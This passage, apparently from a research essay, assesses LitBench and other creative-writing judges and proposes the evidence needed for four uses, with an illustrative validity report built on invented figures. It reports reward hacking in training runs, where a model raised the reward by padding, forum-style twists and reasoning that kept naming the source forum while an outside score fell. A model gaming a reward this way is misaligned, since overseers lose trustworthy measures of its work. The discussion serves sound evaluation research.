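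Earlier work suggests one reason for the difference. *StoryER* (2022) also trained a scorer on upvotes, and that scorer predicted people's preferences better than older methods did. But another method was better at judging coherence. *StoryER* attributes this to its training data, because people rarely write incoherent stories. A scorer trained on few incoherent stories has little chance to learn how much readers dislike them.

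### Separate conclusions for two uses

#### Comparing judges

LitBench supports the claim that one judge predicts this forum's votes on human-written stories better than another. For two judges that are each right a little over 70% of the time, the smallest gap we can distinguish from chance is about 2.5 points, assuming their results are independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead of 2.1 points over DeepSeek R1 is below that threshold. The true threshold could be higher, because many pairs share a prompt or a story, or lower, because both judges were tested on the same pairs.

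The claim doesn't extend to judges of creative writing in general. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced a set of 1,800 English and Chinese pairs matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Ordinary reward models scored 52.7% on it, and those that reasoned before deciding did much better. On LitBench, however, reasoning lowered accuracy. A developer deciding whether a judge should reason first would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two benchmarks.

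LitBench is therefore sensible to use as one test among several, as *EnGRICH* (2026) does by averaging its score with those of six other benchmarks. A designer who needs a judge for a leaderboard of models should add pairs of machine-written stories that readers have compared.

Some researchers go further and use a LitBench-trained judge to compare models' writing. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, a Llama model trained with the paper's new method won 88.2% of comparisons with the original model, while its EQ-Bench score rose only from 40.20 to 41.99. These results are compatible, since a model that writes slightly better can win consistently. But which training method is best also depends on the measure. Of the three unlearning methods tested, an older one had the highest EQ-Bench score, 42.56, and the lowest win rate, 68.75%. Because the size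 and order of the improvements depend on the scorer, "improves creativity" is too broad a summary of the results.

#### Training a writing model

The evidence counts against using LitBench's reward model as the only reward in a long training run. One run by Baldo and colleagues raised the reward but lowered an outside score. During that run, the share of the model's private reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%, although the reasoning was not scored.

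In the parallel run with penalties, the language model that looked for bad habits repeatedly flagged excessive length. Balancing LitBench's pairs for length had not removed the problem. The language model also flagged final twists that reveal a hidden hero. Such twists do well on the forum but become tiresome when a model uses them in every story.

LitBench isn't unusual in this respect. *RLMR* (2025) describes a training run whose only reward came from a different writing reward model. That run achieved the highest writing reward of the methods compared, but the model's answers became much longer and it followed instructions less well.

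A developer could still use the LitBench reward model to guide short training runs, with readers comparing saved copies of the model being trained, or to discard the weakest of many drafts. The human check gives some support for discarding drafts, since that resembles choosing between the best and worst of 64.

### Minimum evidence for four uses

No published standard specifies how much evidence each use of a creative-writing score needs. The table below is an original proposal based on the studies and calculations in earlier sections. It assumes that stories are up to 300 words long and that reading takes three minutes per story, or six per pair. The steps are listed in the order they would be carried out.

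| Step | Evidence | Texts | Reader hours | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written claim, use and rival explanations | 0 | 0 | All four uses |
| 2 | Automatic checks: repeated ratings, padding, false bylines | 200 | 0 | All four uses |
| 3 | One reader's choice in each of 100 pairs | 200 | 10 | Private development |
| 4 | Review of the prompts by five writers | 40 prompts | 10 | Public ranking, training reward |
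| 5 | Edit tests, with three readers checking each edit | 380 | 65 | Public ranking, training reward, judging people's work |
| 6 | Error estimate, and correlations with other benchmarks | 2,400 | 0 | Public ranking |
| 7 | Ratings by ten readers | 240 | 120 | Public ranking, training reward, judging people's work |
| 8 | Trial of whether users of the ranking get better stories | 400 | 20 | Public ranking |
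| 9 | Readers' comparisons of three saved copies with the original model | 1,800 | 90 | Training reward |
| 10 | The same stories in two dialects, with three readers per pair | 200 | 30, plus writing time | Judging people's work |
| 11 | Three readers for each of 100 rejected entries | 100 | 15 per contest | Judging people's work |

Private development needs 10 reader hours, a public ranking 215, a training reward 285 and judging people's work 230. Fein and colleagues paid crowdworkers $12 an hour, and at that rate the reading for a public ranking would cost $2,580. Experts cost more and may need training. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* draws on a set of pairs for which 11 professional evaluators each spent eight hours learning the rating scale, a total of 88 hours before anyone rated a text. The reader hours would nearly double for stories of 550 words, the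 average length in LitBench.

Private development needs the least evidence because a mistake mainly wastes some of the developer's time. A check with 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it can detect only a judge that is badly wrong. If the developer later advertises the result, it becomes a public claim and needs the same evidence as a public ranking.

Tests that take little work and could refute the claim come first. A judge that gives a story an extra point for padding fails at step 2, before any reader has started work. If the judge will be used to score people's work, the stories in steps 5 and 7 must also be written by people, because evidence from machine-written stories may not apply to human-written ones.

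Step 11 is for the editor who reads only the top tenth of 2,000 entries. If the readers find nothing worth publishing among 100 randomly chosen rejects, up to 3% of all the rejects could still be worth publishing. That would be 54 of the 1,800 rejects, so the editor may want to check more than 100.

### A validity report for the example benchmark

A designer who has done this work should publish the result on one page, with the failures as prominent as the successes. The report below uses the invented figures from earlier sections and three new ones: a craft rating of 7.6 for Model A, a craft rating of 7.3 for Model B, and a smallest detectable difference of 0.55 points, from repeating the error calculation for craft alone.

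> **Original short fiction from prompts, version 1: validity report**
>
> The scores cover English stories of up to 300 words, each written from one prompt in one attempt at the published settings. Two LLM judges rated 2,400 stories, which 20 models wrote from 40 prompts. The public ranking uses only the craft rating.
>
> | Claim | Evidence | Does it hold? |
> |---|---|---|
> | A model that leads by 0.55 points or more writes better-crafted stories | Judges noticed 82% of damage to craft. Ratings correlated 0.80 (0.55 to 0.92) with readers' judgments across models | Yes, but ornate language alone can add 0.3 points |
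> | Model A writes better than Model B | Their craft ratings are 7.6 and 7.3 | No, they are tied |
> | The craft rating reflects more than general capability | Ratings correlated 0.53 (0.10 to 0.79) with readers' judgments after removing capability | Probably |
> | The originality rating measures originality | Judges noticed 34% of lost ideas. Ratings correlated 0.24 with readers' judgments of single stories | No, and the rating is under review |
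> | The craft rating can pick the best of one model's stories | Ratings correlated 0.52 with readers' judgments of single stories, across all models together | Not tested within one model |
> | The craft rating can serve as a training reward | Readers preferred the trained model 58% of the time after 50 steps and 41% after 200 | Yes, for about 50 steps with readers checking, but only one model was tested |
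> | People who use the ranking get better stories | A trial is planned | Not tested |
> | The scores apply to human writers, or to creativity in general | None | No |
>
> This report does not cover repetition across a model's stories, or requests unlike published fiction, such as personal birthday stories. The next review is in three months and will use 240 new stories and ten readers. This report stops being valid if a judge or the judge prompt changes.

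Picking the best story has its own row because the correlation of 0.52 comes from 240 stories by 20 models, so part of it reflects differences between strong and weak models. The judges might predict readers' opinions much less well among twelve stories by the same model. An editor who wants to use the judges to choose among one model's stories should first have readers rate several stories by that model.
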